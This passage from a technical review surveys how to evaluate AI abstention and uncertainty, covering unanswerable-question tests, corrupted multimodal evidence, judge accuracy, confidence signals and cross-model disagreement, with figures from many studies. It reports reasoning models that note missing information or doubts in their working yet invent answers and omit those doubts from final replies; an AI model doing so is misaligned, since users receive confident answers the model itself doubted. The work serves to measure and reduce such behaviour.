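*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2025) tested five open reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems altered to be unsolvable. The models were told to reply "I don't know" to any problem they couldn't solve, and did so between 17% and 54% of the time. Otherwise they mostly made up the missing information or kept reasoning until they ran out of space. Their working often contained doubts that they left out of their final answers.

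Liu and colleagues then interrupted the failed attempts and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the attempts that had run out of space, the model could correctly say "I don't know" at some point. They also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. By the end of the working, most of these could distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones with over 80% accuracy. The classifiers may have picked up side effects of how the problems were altered. Still, when Liu and colleagues used this information to prompt the models to abstain, abstention rose to between 61% and 78%, and accuracy on solvable problems fell by less than 3 points.

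*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, November 2026) reports the same problem in Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. One of its questions asks for the price of a payphone call but leaves out the initial rate. Even when the 4-billion-parameter model noted in its working that something was missing from a question, it made up an answer more than 40% of the time. If every model on a panel invents the same initial rate, they will agree on an answer that the question does not support.

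How often a model abstains is easy to change. Without special instructions, the models Li and Gu tested abstained on about half of the unanswerable questions. Adding two sentences that told them to answer if they could and otherwise abstain raised this to between 70% and 79%. Ten training steps on the payphone problem alone, which was missing a rate, raised it to 86% in the two larger models, but their accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 to 4 points. When Li and Gu restored the rate and trained on that version instead, the gain disappeared. A test result for a model given one set of instructions may therefore not hold for the same model inside a system that instructs it differently.

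*Abstain-R1* (2026) found that stronger reasoning models were not consistently better at handling unanswerable questions. None of these follow-ups included the strongest models of late 2026, which may behave differently.

### Corrupting the evidence step by step

Unanswerable questions test whether a system notices missing information, but it should also notice contradictory evidence. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026) tested this in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, using models that can take in video, audio and text together. They chose 27 subjects, such as a barking dog, and presented each one in all three forms. Then they replaced one, two or all three forms with material about something else. They used 255 questions, each with eight combinations of original and replaced material and with both real and AI-generated recordings, for a total of 4,080 test cases.

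Each question has five options, including one to abstain. To set the standard, two people independently judged what the evidence supported in each case, and a third settled any disagreement. The table compares the human abstention rate with those of three of the ten models on the AI-generated recordings.

| Abstention rate | Nothing replaced | One form replaced | Two replaced | All three replaced |
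|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0% | 0% | 1.2% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.2% | 5.5% | 20.0% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 7.5% | 18.2% | 43.8% | 81.4% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.4% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 14.9% |

All ten models abstained more as the evidence got worse, but none changed as sharply as the human judgements did. In some cases their confidence barely fell. Gemini 2.5's average confidence fell from 99.7% with nothing replaced to 96.9% with everything replaced, while its rate of correct responses fell from 96.5% to 60.0%. Asking the models to reason step by step brought eight of the ten closer to the human rates overall, but with everything replaced it made the models less likely to abstain on average.

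The human standard is debatable when only one of the three original forms remains. The video, audio and text then usually show three different things, and the main clue to which one matters is how well each fits the answer options. A model that abstains may be behaving sensibly. The case for abstaining is much stronger when all three forms are wrong.

To adapt the method to a multi-model system that reads documents, an evaluator can replace relevant passages one at a time with passages that support other answers. If every model reads the same documents, a single false passage can mislead all the models, so at each step the evaluator should record how often they still disagree as well as how often the system abstains.

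### Marking the answers

A person or a model has to decide whether each response counts as an abstention. AbstentionBench used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, as its judge. To check it, the researchers labelled 300 responses by hand as full abstentions, partial abstentions or answers, and discussed any disagreements. They used half the responses to improve the judge and the other half to test it.

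The judge agreed with the human labels 88% of the time, though a later paper, *TIAR* (2026), gives 82.3% for the same judge. The judge caught 83% of the real abstentions, and 86% of its abstention labels were right. GPT-4o had about the same accuracy in this role, but it caught fewer of the abstentions (77%) and more of its abstention labels were right (96%).

The published figures imply that the Llama judge mislabels about 9% of ordinary answers as abstentions. Suppose that the invented system abstains on the 100 questions where all three models differ and answers the other 900. The judge would correctly label about 83 of the abstentions but also mislabel about 79 answers as abstentions. It would therefore report about 162 abstentions, nearly half of them false, and a coverage of 84% instead of the true 90%.

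Errors like these also shrink the differences between systems. If one system really abstains on 20% of questions and another on 60%, this judge's labels would put the rates at about 24% and 53%. AbstentionBench may therefore have understated the harm from reasoning training. But that assumes the judge is equally accurate on every model, and the researchers checked it only on responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which aren't reasoning models.

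The judge's instructions also include the label showing whether the system should have abstained, with a warning that the label may be unreliable. The label could sway the judge in borderline cases, and an evaluator can avoid this risk by leaving it out.

Hedged answers are harder to mark. AbstentionBench's instructions count an approximate answer as an abstention if it comes with a warning that the facts may have changed. That makes sense for a question about current affairs, but "Probably 1648, though I'm not certain" still gives the user a date to act on. If the marking treats it as an abstention, a wrong date carries no penalty. It is better to record the answer a user would take away, mark it right or wrong, and separately record how sure the response sounds. If a response answers only part of a question, the evaluator should mark each part separately.

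Fixed formats avoid some of these problems. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trained a model to put "I don't know" in a marked box, so a simple program could find every abstention. The program works only for systems that use the format, and would miss a response such as "Nobody has established that". Multiple-choice questions are also easy to mark, but the options help the models. When Al Nazi and colleagues removed the options, the accuracy of two Qwen models fell by 25 points, even though the models still had all the original evidence.

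That check used two AI judges, which agreed on 96.6% of the responses. Both came from OpenAI and could make the same mistakes, so their agreement can't replace a comparison with human markers. At least two people should mark a sample that covers every type of question and every system under test, without knowing which system wrote which response. The judge should preferably not belong to the panel, because it may accept the panel's errors. The section on disagreement between models covers similar problems in deciding whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

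### Repeating questions across days and wordings

A single run can overstate how well a system usually performs. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports on a 2026 benchmark in which the British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Staff marked the responses by hand for factual accuracy, transparency (which includes admitting uncertainty), timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

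Many of the responses were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims associated with the more sensitive questions. But some responses presented old information as current, and several gave a single rule for the whole UK when the four nations have different ones. In a few cases the chatbots were clearly inconsistent, and one stopped giving a coherent answer. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* defines consistency as giving materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways.

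An answer can change from one day to the next because models generate text partly at random, or because the developer updated the model, the search results changed or the fact itself changed. Asking the same question several times on the same day gives an idea of how much of the variation is random. Publishing the right answer can also change the results, since a chatbot that searches the web might later find it. In an earlier trial, Full Fact therefore listed separately the mistakes it had found before its own articles appeared.

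Even the strongest models are inconsistent on easy questions. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, describes Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, in which models answer such questions repeatedly. The top twelve models each got between 99.3% and 100% of the questions right at least once, but the best of them on consistency, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 92.4% right every time. The exam measures correct answers rather than abstention, but a system that answers a question correctly on only some attempts should not be certain on every attempt.

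Rewording a question serves a similar purpose. If the new wording keeps the meaning, the answer and the confidence should stay about the same. If it removes an ambiguity, for example by adding "in Scotland" to the prescription question, any split in the answers that the ambiguity caused should disappear.

### What to record

For every question and every repeat, the evaluator should keep:

- each model's separate answer and stated confidence, from before it saw the other models' answers
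- the model versions, instructions and settings, including any limit on reasoning
- the date and any documents or search results that the models read
- the output of the vote or merging step, and the final text that the user would see
- any failures, such as timeouts and unreadable answers
- the judge's version, instructions and verdict, and any human mark.

Without the separate answers, nobody could find the 90 questions on which the invented system passed over a right answer. Settings also affect results. Kirichenko and colleagues found that s1.1 did significantly better on reasoning questions when they removed the randomness from its choice of words. Al Nazi and colleagues left unreadable answers out of their accuracy figures, which is harmless if such answers are rare but makes the system look better than it is if they come mostly from hard questions.

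### How many questions are enough

If n questions of one type produce an accuracy of p, a simple 95% interval for the true accuracy is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

In the invented data, the system was right on 30 of the 100 three-way differences. The 95% confidence interval has a margin of 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/100), or about 9 points, so it runs from about 21% to 39%. If an evaluator repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true accuracy.

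| Voting pattern (invented data) | Right | Accuracy | 95% interval | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 665 of 700 | 95% | 93% to 97% | 98% |
| Two against one | 140 of 200 | 70% | 64% to 76% | 90% |
| All different | 30 of 100 | 30% | 21% to 39% | 60% |

The stated confidence is above the interval in every row, so the overconfidence is unlikely to be due to chance. The choice of policy is less certain because the two-against-one interval includes 75%, the threshold for answering at a penalty of 3. On a new set of 1,000 questions, answering the two-against-one questions could easily score better than abstaining.

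Narrowing the three-way interval to 5 points on either side would take about 323 three-way differences. Only one question in ten produces one, so the evaluator would need more than 3,000 questions. The evaluator could use fewer by adding questions that are likely to divide the models, then weighting the results back to the normal mix. If the evaluator added 200 more three-way differences and the system again got 30% right, its raw accuracy over the 1,200 questions would be 74.6%, even though the system had not changed. Weighting each voting pattern by its original share restores the 83.5%.

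The formula fails when there are no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. A rough alternative is to use 3/n as the upper limit on the error rate. A system that handles all 50 false-premise questions correctly could still fail on up to about 6% of such questions in the long run.

Repeating a question adds less information than asking a new one. Asking 22 questions daily for ten weeks gives 1,540 answers from each chatbot, but answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. The equivalent number of independent answers is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of answers per question and r is the correlation between them. With 70 answers per question and an assumed correlation of 0.8, the 1,540 answers are equivalent to about 27 independent ones. Daily repeats can therefore show how much a chatbot's answers vary, but estimating its accuracy on other subjects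 requires more questions.

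## Confidence signals from a single model, and the errors they miss

A panel of three models needs at least three calls per question. An evaluator could instead call one model the same number of times, or ask it how sure it is. Measuring disagreement between models is therefore worthwhile only if it finds errors that these single-model signals miss. A fair comparison tests every signal on the same final answers, with about the same amount of computing.

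Researchers often compare signals by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A random signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. In the invented data, the three voting patterns give an AUROC of about 0.82. If a signal from model A alone scored 0.82 on the same answers, the other two models might still improve accuracy but would add little as a warning of errors.

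### Five ways to get a confidence from one model

**Token probabilities.** A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text about three or four characters long, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. This product shrinks as the answer gets longer, so researchers often average the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Differences in wording are harder to correct for, because they split the probability of a single answer. A model that is certain about the capital of France may divide its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", which makes each look doubtful.

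Multiple-choice questions avoid this because each answer is a single letter. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that Anthropic's largest models at the time were well calibrated in this format. But replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse, because the models chose that option too rarely. Training on human feedback also made the probabilities too extreme. Raising the temperature setting to 2.5, which flattens the probabilities, largely fixed this. At that setting, a 99% to 1% preference between two options becomes about 86% to 14%.

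A prompt can ask a model for a **stated percentage**, a number from 0 to 100 that gives its confidence in its answer. The same percentage can correspond to different accuracy in different models. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several models a quiz on reading charts. Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.6-sol both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but Gemini was right 84% of the time and GPT was right 97% of the time. Fable 5 was also right 97% of the time, but its average stated confidence was only 89%.

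On very hard problems, a model's stated probabilities can be far too high and still be informative. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was asked to choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. It was highly overconfident, but more often than not it gave higher chances to the problems it went on to solve. Newer models don't always state better probabilities. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but the worst probabilities came from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's most recent models in the test.

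Kadavath and colleagues measure confidence by asking a model whether its own answer is true, a method they call **P(True)**. After the model answers a question, a second prompt shows it that answer and asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False. The confidence is the probability the model gives to "(A)". Without worked examples in the prompt, this was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Examples helped, and so did showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them, at least on short questions.

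**Self-consistency** is the share of answers that match the most common one when the evaluator asks the same question several times in separate conversations. Measuring it needs no access to probabilities, but the answers must be able to vary, and some services don't let the user control how much. For example, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) could not set a temperature for Claude Sonnet 5 in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*.

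**Semantic entropy.** This measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, collect ten answers and put two in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. A language model makes that judgement. If p is a group's share of the probability, then

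semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p,

where the sum runs over the groups. The original version calculates p from token probabilities. A simpler version just counts answers, so three out of ten gives p = 0.3, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it worked about as well. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the counted version underestimates the true entropy. One reason is that a small sample can miss rare answers.

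| Signal | Access needed | Cost beyond the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities | None |
| Stated percentage | Text | A few more tokens |
| P(True) | Probabilities, or text if the model states a number | One short call, plus any extra answers it is shown |
| Self-consistency | Text | A full call for each extra answer |
| Semantic entropy | Text for the counted version | A full call for each extra answer, plus the grouping |

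Probabilities are not always available. A user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message stating that reasoning models don't support them, though GPT-5.1 still returned some. The repeated calls also take a lot of computation with reasoning models, which write out their working every time. Grouping ten answers adds between 18 and 90 checks of whether one answer implies another, depending on the number of groups. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) describes a substitute that uses less computation by estimating semantic entropy from a model's internal activity in a single pass, but this requires access to the model itself.

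### A ten-answer example

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. In this invented example, it replies "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" twice, "The capital is Canberra" once, "Sydney" twice and "Melbourne" once. Matching the exact words would give a self-consistency of only 40%. By meaning, there are seven answers for Canberra, two for Sydney and one for Melbourne, so self-consistency is 70%. The semantic entropy is

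−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.

Semantic entropy also depends on how the minority answers are distributed, which self-consistency ignores.

| Sizes of the groups (invented data) | Self-consistency | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0 |
| 7, 3 | 70% | 0.61 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 70% | 0.80 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 70% | 0.94 |
| Ten groups of 1 | 10% | 2.30 |

The grouping can go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when a television service launched. One answer gave only the year, 1998, and two gave 1 October 1998. The method put the year-only answer in a separate group from the other two and raised a false alarm.

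If all ten answers had been "Sydney", self-consistency would be 100% and semantic entropy zero, exactly as for ten correct answers.

### Which signal finds the most errors

The ranking of confidence signals changes from study to study. Farquhar and colleagues tested free-text answers from open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, had an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning. Grouping matters much less when the answers are letters or numbers. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) compared entropy with and without grouping on such tasks and found no measurable benefit, as one would expect when equal answers already look alike.

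Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 trivia questions, keeping 99 after checking the answer key. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet. Agreement with three further answers had an AUROC of only 0.765 and 0.790, perhaps partly because it can take only four values. These figures are rough because the models made only nine and eight errors, respectively. Rewording the request for confidence in the same answers moved stated confidence across an 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of them.

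Combining two signals may be the best option. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open reasoning models on 17 sets of questions. Their combined score averages self-consistency and the confidence stated with the majority answer.

| AUROC | Stated confidence, 1 answer | Stated confidence, 8 answers | Self-consistency, 8 answers | Combined, 2 answers | Combined, 8 answers |
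|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Other science and technical subjects | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities, law and business | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

The combined score with only two answers beat either signal alone with eight. That makes it a demanding baseline for a panel, since it takes fewer calls than asking three models. But Meyer and colleagues got no reliable benefit from the same kind of average, so an evaluator should check that it works on the questions being tested.

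### Ding's audit of self-consistency

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested self-consistency on a much larger scale. Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course ran GPT-4.1 and two smaller OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. The models answered each question 50 times per run, giving 265,000 answers in total.

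Ding measured the rank correlation between self-consistency and whether the majority answer was right. Across 12 combinations of model, prompt and test, it ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 would mean no relationship. More consistent answers therefore tended to be right more often in every combination, but the relationship was never strong.

| Model | Wrong on GPQA overall | GPQA results with at least 80% self-consistency | Wrong among those | Rank correlation, GPQA | Rank correlation, AIME |
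|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 60% | 50% | 50% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 48% | 62% | 36% | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, reasoning step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% | 0.20 | 0.31 |

(GPT-4.1-mini appeared in several comparisons. The row without step-by-step reasoning comes from its comparison with GPT-4.1.)

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model, but its consistency was the least useful for predicting whether its answers were correct. When at least 80% of its answers to a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time, compared with 52% overall. A system that answered only in those cases would leave 23% of questions unanswered to reduce its error rate by four points. The same rule reduced the error rate by 14 points for GPT-4.1-mini with step-by-step reasoning.

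More samples would not have solved this, because repeated sampling gives a more precise estimate of which answer a model prefers, even if that answer is false. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every person who tested it, despite differences in their prompts. Self-consistency was more useful for saving computation, since stopping once the answers reached a consensus used 60% fewer samples with the same error rate.

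Some of the consistency came from the order of the options. Ding shuffled them on 48 questions and found that GPT-4.1-mini kept the same majority answer across orders only 35% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 56% of the time. Both models chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. An evaluator using multiple-choice questions should shuffle the options between samples to avoid mistaking a preference for a letter for knowledge.

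The audit has several limits. The participants wrote their own prompts, may have shared code and did not record the exact model versions. Ding later repeated part of the test with recorded versions from April 2025, and GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than GPT-4.1-mini but no more accurate. Some GPQA questions may also have wrong answer keys, which would make a correct, consistent model look confidently wrong. The models tested are older and were not trained to reason before answering, so the 48% is weak evidence of current systems' error rate.

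The problem persists in newer models. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, all three extra answers supported the original answer on four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight errors.

Ding also ran an exploratory check on three Claude models, using ten answers to each of 48 GPQA questions. The largest, Claude Opus 4.7, reached 80% self-consistency on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those majority answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the error rate at that level of consistency was 20%.

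More importantly for a panel, the Claude models often shared GPT-4.1's mistakes. Ding counted how often a Claude model and GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. The expected rate of these matches accounts for each model's preference for certain answer letters.

| Model compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
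| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The excess is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. The percentages are very uncertain because there are so few questions, and faulty answer keys could explain some of the matches. Even so, we can't assume that a second provider's model makes independent mistakes.

### Why confident errors go undetected

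Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy for what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. They state that it does not help with errors a model makes consistently. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and found an AUROC of only 0.58. Wrong answers had slightly higher entropy on average, but the difference was too small to be very useful.

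Token probabilities might catch a few of these errors. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out that a model could in principle repeat a wrong answer while assigning it a low probability. This should be uncommon with ordinary random sampling, because a meaning with a 50% chance of appearing each time will appear ten times in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts.

Training a model to predict its own accuracy helps only partly. In the study by Yax and colleagues, the stated confidence of the ten models had almost no correlation with their accuracy before training (0.04). The researchers then trained each model, together with a small component that read its internal activity, to predict the probability it would give to the correct option. On subjects kept out of the training data, the correlation rose to 0.73.

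However, the predictions mostly tracked consistency on questions unlike the training data. Yax and colleagues measured consistency by how concentrated each model's probabilities were on one option, using 1 − H/ln M, where H is the entropy and M the number of options. This measure is closely related to self-consistency. When one model trained on medical questions was tested on new medical subjects, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training data, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. Models trained on arithmetic again tracked consistency when tested on science or medicine.

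This misses confident errors because the consistency score doesn't depend on which option is right. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%. Its consistency score is 0.88, but its accuracy on that question is 97% if the favoured option is right and 1% if it is wrong. A prediction based on the score would be the same in both cases. The medical model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, even though it did worse than that on many questions because it consistently chose a wrong option.

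Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learned to detect how settled their own answer was, which works on any subject, and separately learned to predict how well they usually did on familiar kinds of question, much as an outside observer might from their results. Only this second ability can reveal a consistent error, and it did not carry over to unfamiliar subjects. Evaluators should therefore test a trained confidence signal on subjects absent from its training data, since a random sample of similar questions would make it look better than it is.

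### Checking whether an answer survives a new option

Models sometimes make confident errors even when they have the right information. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) gives examples in which such answers had high probability and low semantic entropy. In *HACK* (2025), when models answered incorrectly despite knowing the answer, they were highly certain in 9% to 43% of cases, depending on the model, prompt and measure. Repeating the same prompt is unlikely to expose these errors, but changing the prompt might.

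Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Second Guess*, propose a way to decide when to abstain on multiple-choice questions. The model answers once with the original four options and again with "I don't know" added at a random position. The system keeps the answer if the model chooses it both times and abstains otherwise. The method needs two calls to the model and no access to its probabilities.

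They tested four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of four datasets, for 1,600 answers in total. Their main measure, composite risk, is the share of questions on which the system gives a wrong answer or discards a right one. Composite risk fell from 40.3% to 29.4%. Asking the models to check their own answers reduced it only to 32.6%, and offering "I don't know" in a single prompt, only to 38.0%.

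Their detailed results show what happened to the original answers.

| Original answer | Total | Kept | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 956 | 807 | 149 |
| Wrong | 644 | 322 | 322 |

The models chose "I don't know" only 32 times. Nearly all the benefit came from answers that switched from one ordinary option to another. Adding the new option also changed the layout of the question, and the comparison did not include a meaningless fifth option, so the words "I don't know" may have contributed little to the benefit. The benefit was smaller where a model was already accurate, and the tests did not include large models or step-by-step reasoning.

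The check missed half of the wrong answers. Composite risk counts a wrong answer and a discarded right answer as equally bad, which corresponds to a penalty of k = 1. At k = 1, the method raises the total score from 312 to 485. At k = 3, it raises the score from −976 to −159, which is still worse than always abstaining.

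## Measuring disagreement between different models

A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia ten times out of ten looks certain by every measure of its own consistency. If a second model answers "Canberra", the evaluator has a reason to doubt the first.

The simplest way to use this evidence is to check whether the models on the panel disagree. *LLMs as a Jury* reports how often four models from different families gave unanimous answers to mathematics problems and how often those answers were right. Those figures also give the panel's accuracy when the models disagreed.

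| Test, from *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) | Unanimous | Right when unanimous | Right when split (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 93.5% | 98.5% | about 80% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 85.0% | 99.5% | about 73% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 53.4% | 92.5% | about 52% |

A split was a strong warning on all three tests. But the number of splits is, by itself, weak evidence about accuracy. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) cites measurements in which frontier models of similar accuracy disagreed on 16% to 38% of multiple-choice questions, and notes that these rates also depend on the number of possible answers and on how much the models' training overlaps. Two models guessing at random differ half the time on yes-or-no questions and three-quarters of the time on questions with four options.

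A split between models is also binary, and it is hard to define for long answers. Researchers have therefore tried scores based on the meaning of the answers, on the probability one model assigns to another's text, and on the probabilities that several models assign to "yes".

### Comparing answers by meaning

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare a model's answers with one another and then with other models' answers. A similarity score rates how close two texts are in meaning, with 1 for identical texts. If S_own is the average similarity among the model's own answers and S_cross is their average similarity to the other models' answers, then

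within-model uncertainty = 1 − S_own

added uncertainty = S_own − S_cross

total uncertainty = 1 − S_cross.

Hamidieh and colleagues call the first two aleatoric and epistemic. The labels are approximate, because a model's answers can also vary when it lacks knowledge.

Suppose model A answers "Sydney" and "It's Sydney", and the similarity between them is 0.9. The method also compares each answer with itself, so S_own is (1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.9)/4 = 0.95. Model B answers "Canberra" in two different wordings, and the four similarities between A's answers and B's answers have an average of 0.35. Within-model uncertainty is then 0.05, added uncertainty is 0.60 and total uncertainty is 0.65. The second row of the table shows this case.

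| Situation (invented data) | S_own | S_cross | Within-model | Added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models settled on the right answer | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| A settled, B settled on something else | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Every model's answers vary | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| All models settled on the same wrong answer | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

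S_own cancels when the two parts are added, so the total measures only how far a model's answers are from the panel's. The method requires no training and uses only the text of the answers, so it also works with commercial models.

The main experiment used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They answered the first 100 prompts from each of ten tasks, including trivia, arithmetic, translation and summarising. Hamidieh and colleagues calculated within-model uncertainty from ten answers by one model, and total uncertainty from two answers by each of the five, so that both scores used ten answers. The table gives each score's AUROC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), averaged over the five models.

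| Task | Within-model | Added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.582 | 0.654 | 0.733 |
| CoQA (conversations about a passage) | 0.659 | 0.774 | 0.800 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.774 | 0.600 | 0.817 |
| GSM8K | 0.617 | 0.529 | 0.651 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.533 | 0.541 | 0.557 |

Total uncertainty beat within-model uncertainty on all ten tasks, with the largest gain in AUROC, 0.15, on HotpotQA. If the system answered only the 80% of HotpotQA questions it was most certain about, its accuracy would be 69.2% using total uncertainty and 66.2% using within-model uncertainty. The large gain on CoQA is less certain because the models got 93% to 97% of those questions right, so each model's AUROC depends on only three to seven wrong answers.

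Two commercial models were also tested on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions. Total uncertainty raised the AUROC for GPT-4o from 0.59 to 0.70 and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 0.53 to 0.58, which is still not much better than chance.

In one comparison on TriviaQA, taking one answer from each of five models gave an AUROC 0.08 to 0.16 higher than taking 20 answers from a single model. For Mistral, Hamidieh and colleagues compared total uncertainty with 15 other scores on eight tasks. Total uncertainty had the highest average, 0.718 against 0.639 for the runner-up, but at least one single-model score did better on four of the tasks.

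Added uncertainty is a poor signal by itself, with an average AUROC between 0.52 and 0.55 on six of the ten tasks. It is most useful when a model seems sure. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest within-model uncertainty, wrong answers had clearly higher added uncertainty than right ones.

### Measuring a second model's surprise

Comparing answers requires every model to write at least one. Gorbett and Jana instead have a second model read the first model's answer, which takes much less computation. As it reads, the second model assigns a probability to each token. For an answer of T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T, the score is

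surprise = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln p_t).

Cross-model perplexity measures how improbable one model's answer is according to a second model. A one-word answer scores 1.1 if the second model gives it a probability of 0.9, and 100 if the probability is 0.01. Because the score averages over tokens, a single improbable token raises it less in a longer answer. If one token has a probability of 0.01 and all the others have 0.9, the score is 5.0 for a three-token answer but only 1.7 for a ten-token answer.

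A related score, cross-model entropy, averages how widely the second model spreads its probabilities at each position in the first model's answer, regardless of which token the first model chose. Both scores require the second model's probabilities for text it did not write. The first model only has to supply its answer, so an open model could check a commercial one.

Gorbett and Jana tested seven open models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, surprise had a mean AUROC of 0.73 over 15 pairs of models, compared with 0.59 for the entropy of the first model's own probabilities. In the clearest case, OLMo-7B's own entropy was no better than chance (0.50), while Qwen-7B's surprise at OLMo-7B's answers had an AUROC of 0.90.

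The next table compares the signals on all four tests. It covers only pairs in which the second model was more accurate by over 5 points.

| Mean AUROC | First model's own entropy | First model's semantic entropy, 10 answers | Second model's surprise | Second model's entropy | Whether the second model's answer differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.586 | 0.611 | 0.749 | 0.628 | 0.756 |
| TriviaQA with a passage to read | 0.719 | 0.747 | 0.679 | 0.759 | 0.782 |
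| TriviaQA without a passage | 0.774 | 0.804 | 0.761 | 0.737 | 0.789 |
| GSM8K | 0.584 | 0.728 | 0.623 | 0.621 | 0.898 |

On both versions of TriviaQA, the first model's entropy beat the second model's surprise. Without a passage, semantic entropy from one model beat every signal that used two. Surprise did worst when Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B's answers about a passage. Its AUROC was 0.42, worse than chance, while Mistral's entropy scored 0.85. The two models were almost equally accurate on that test, and Gorbett and Jana suggest that surprise fails when the second model has the same gaps in its knowledge as the first.

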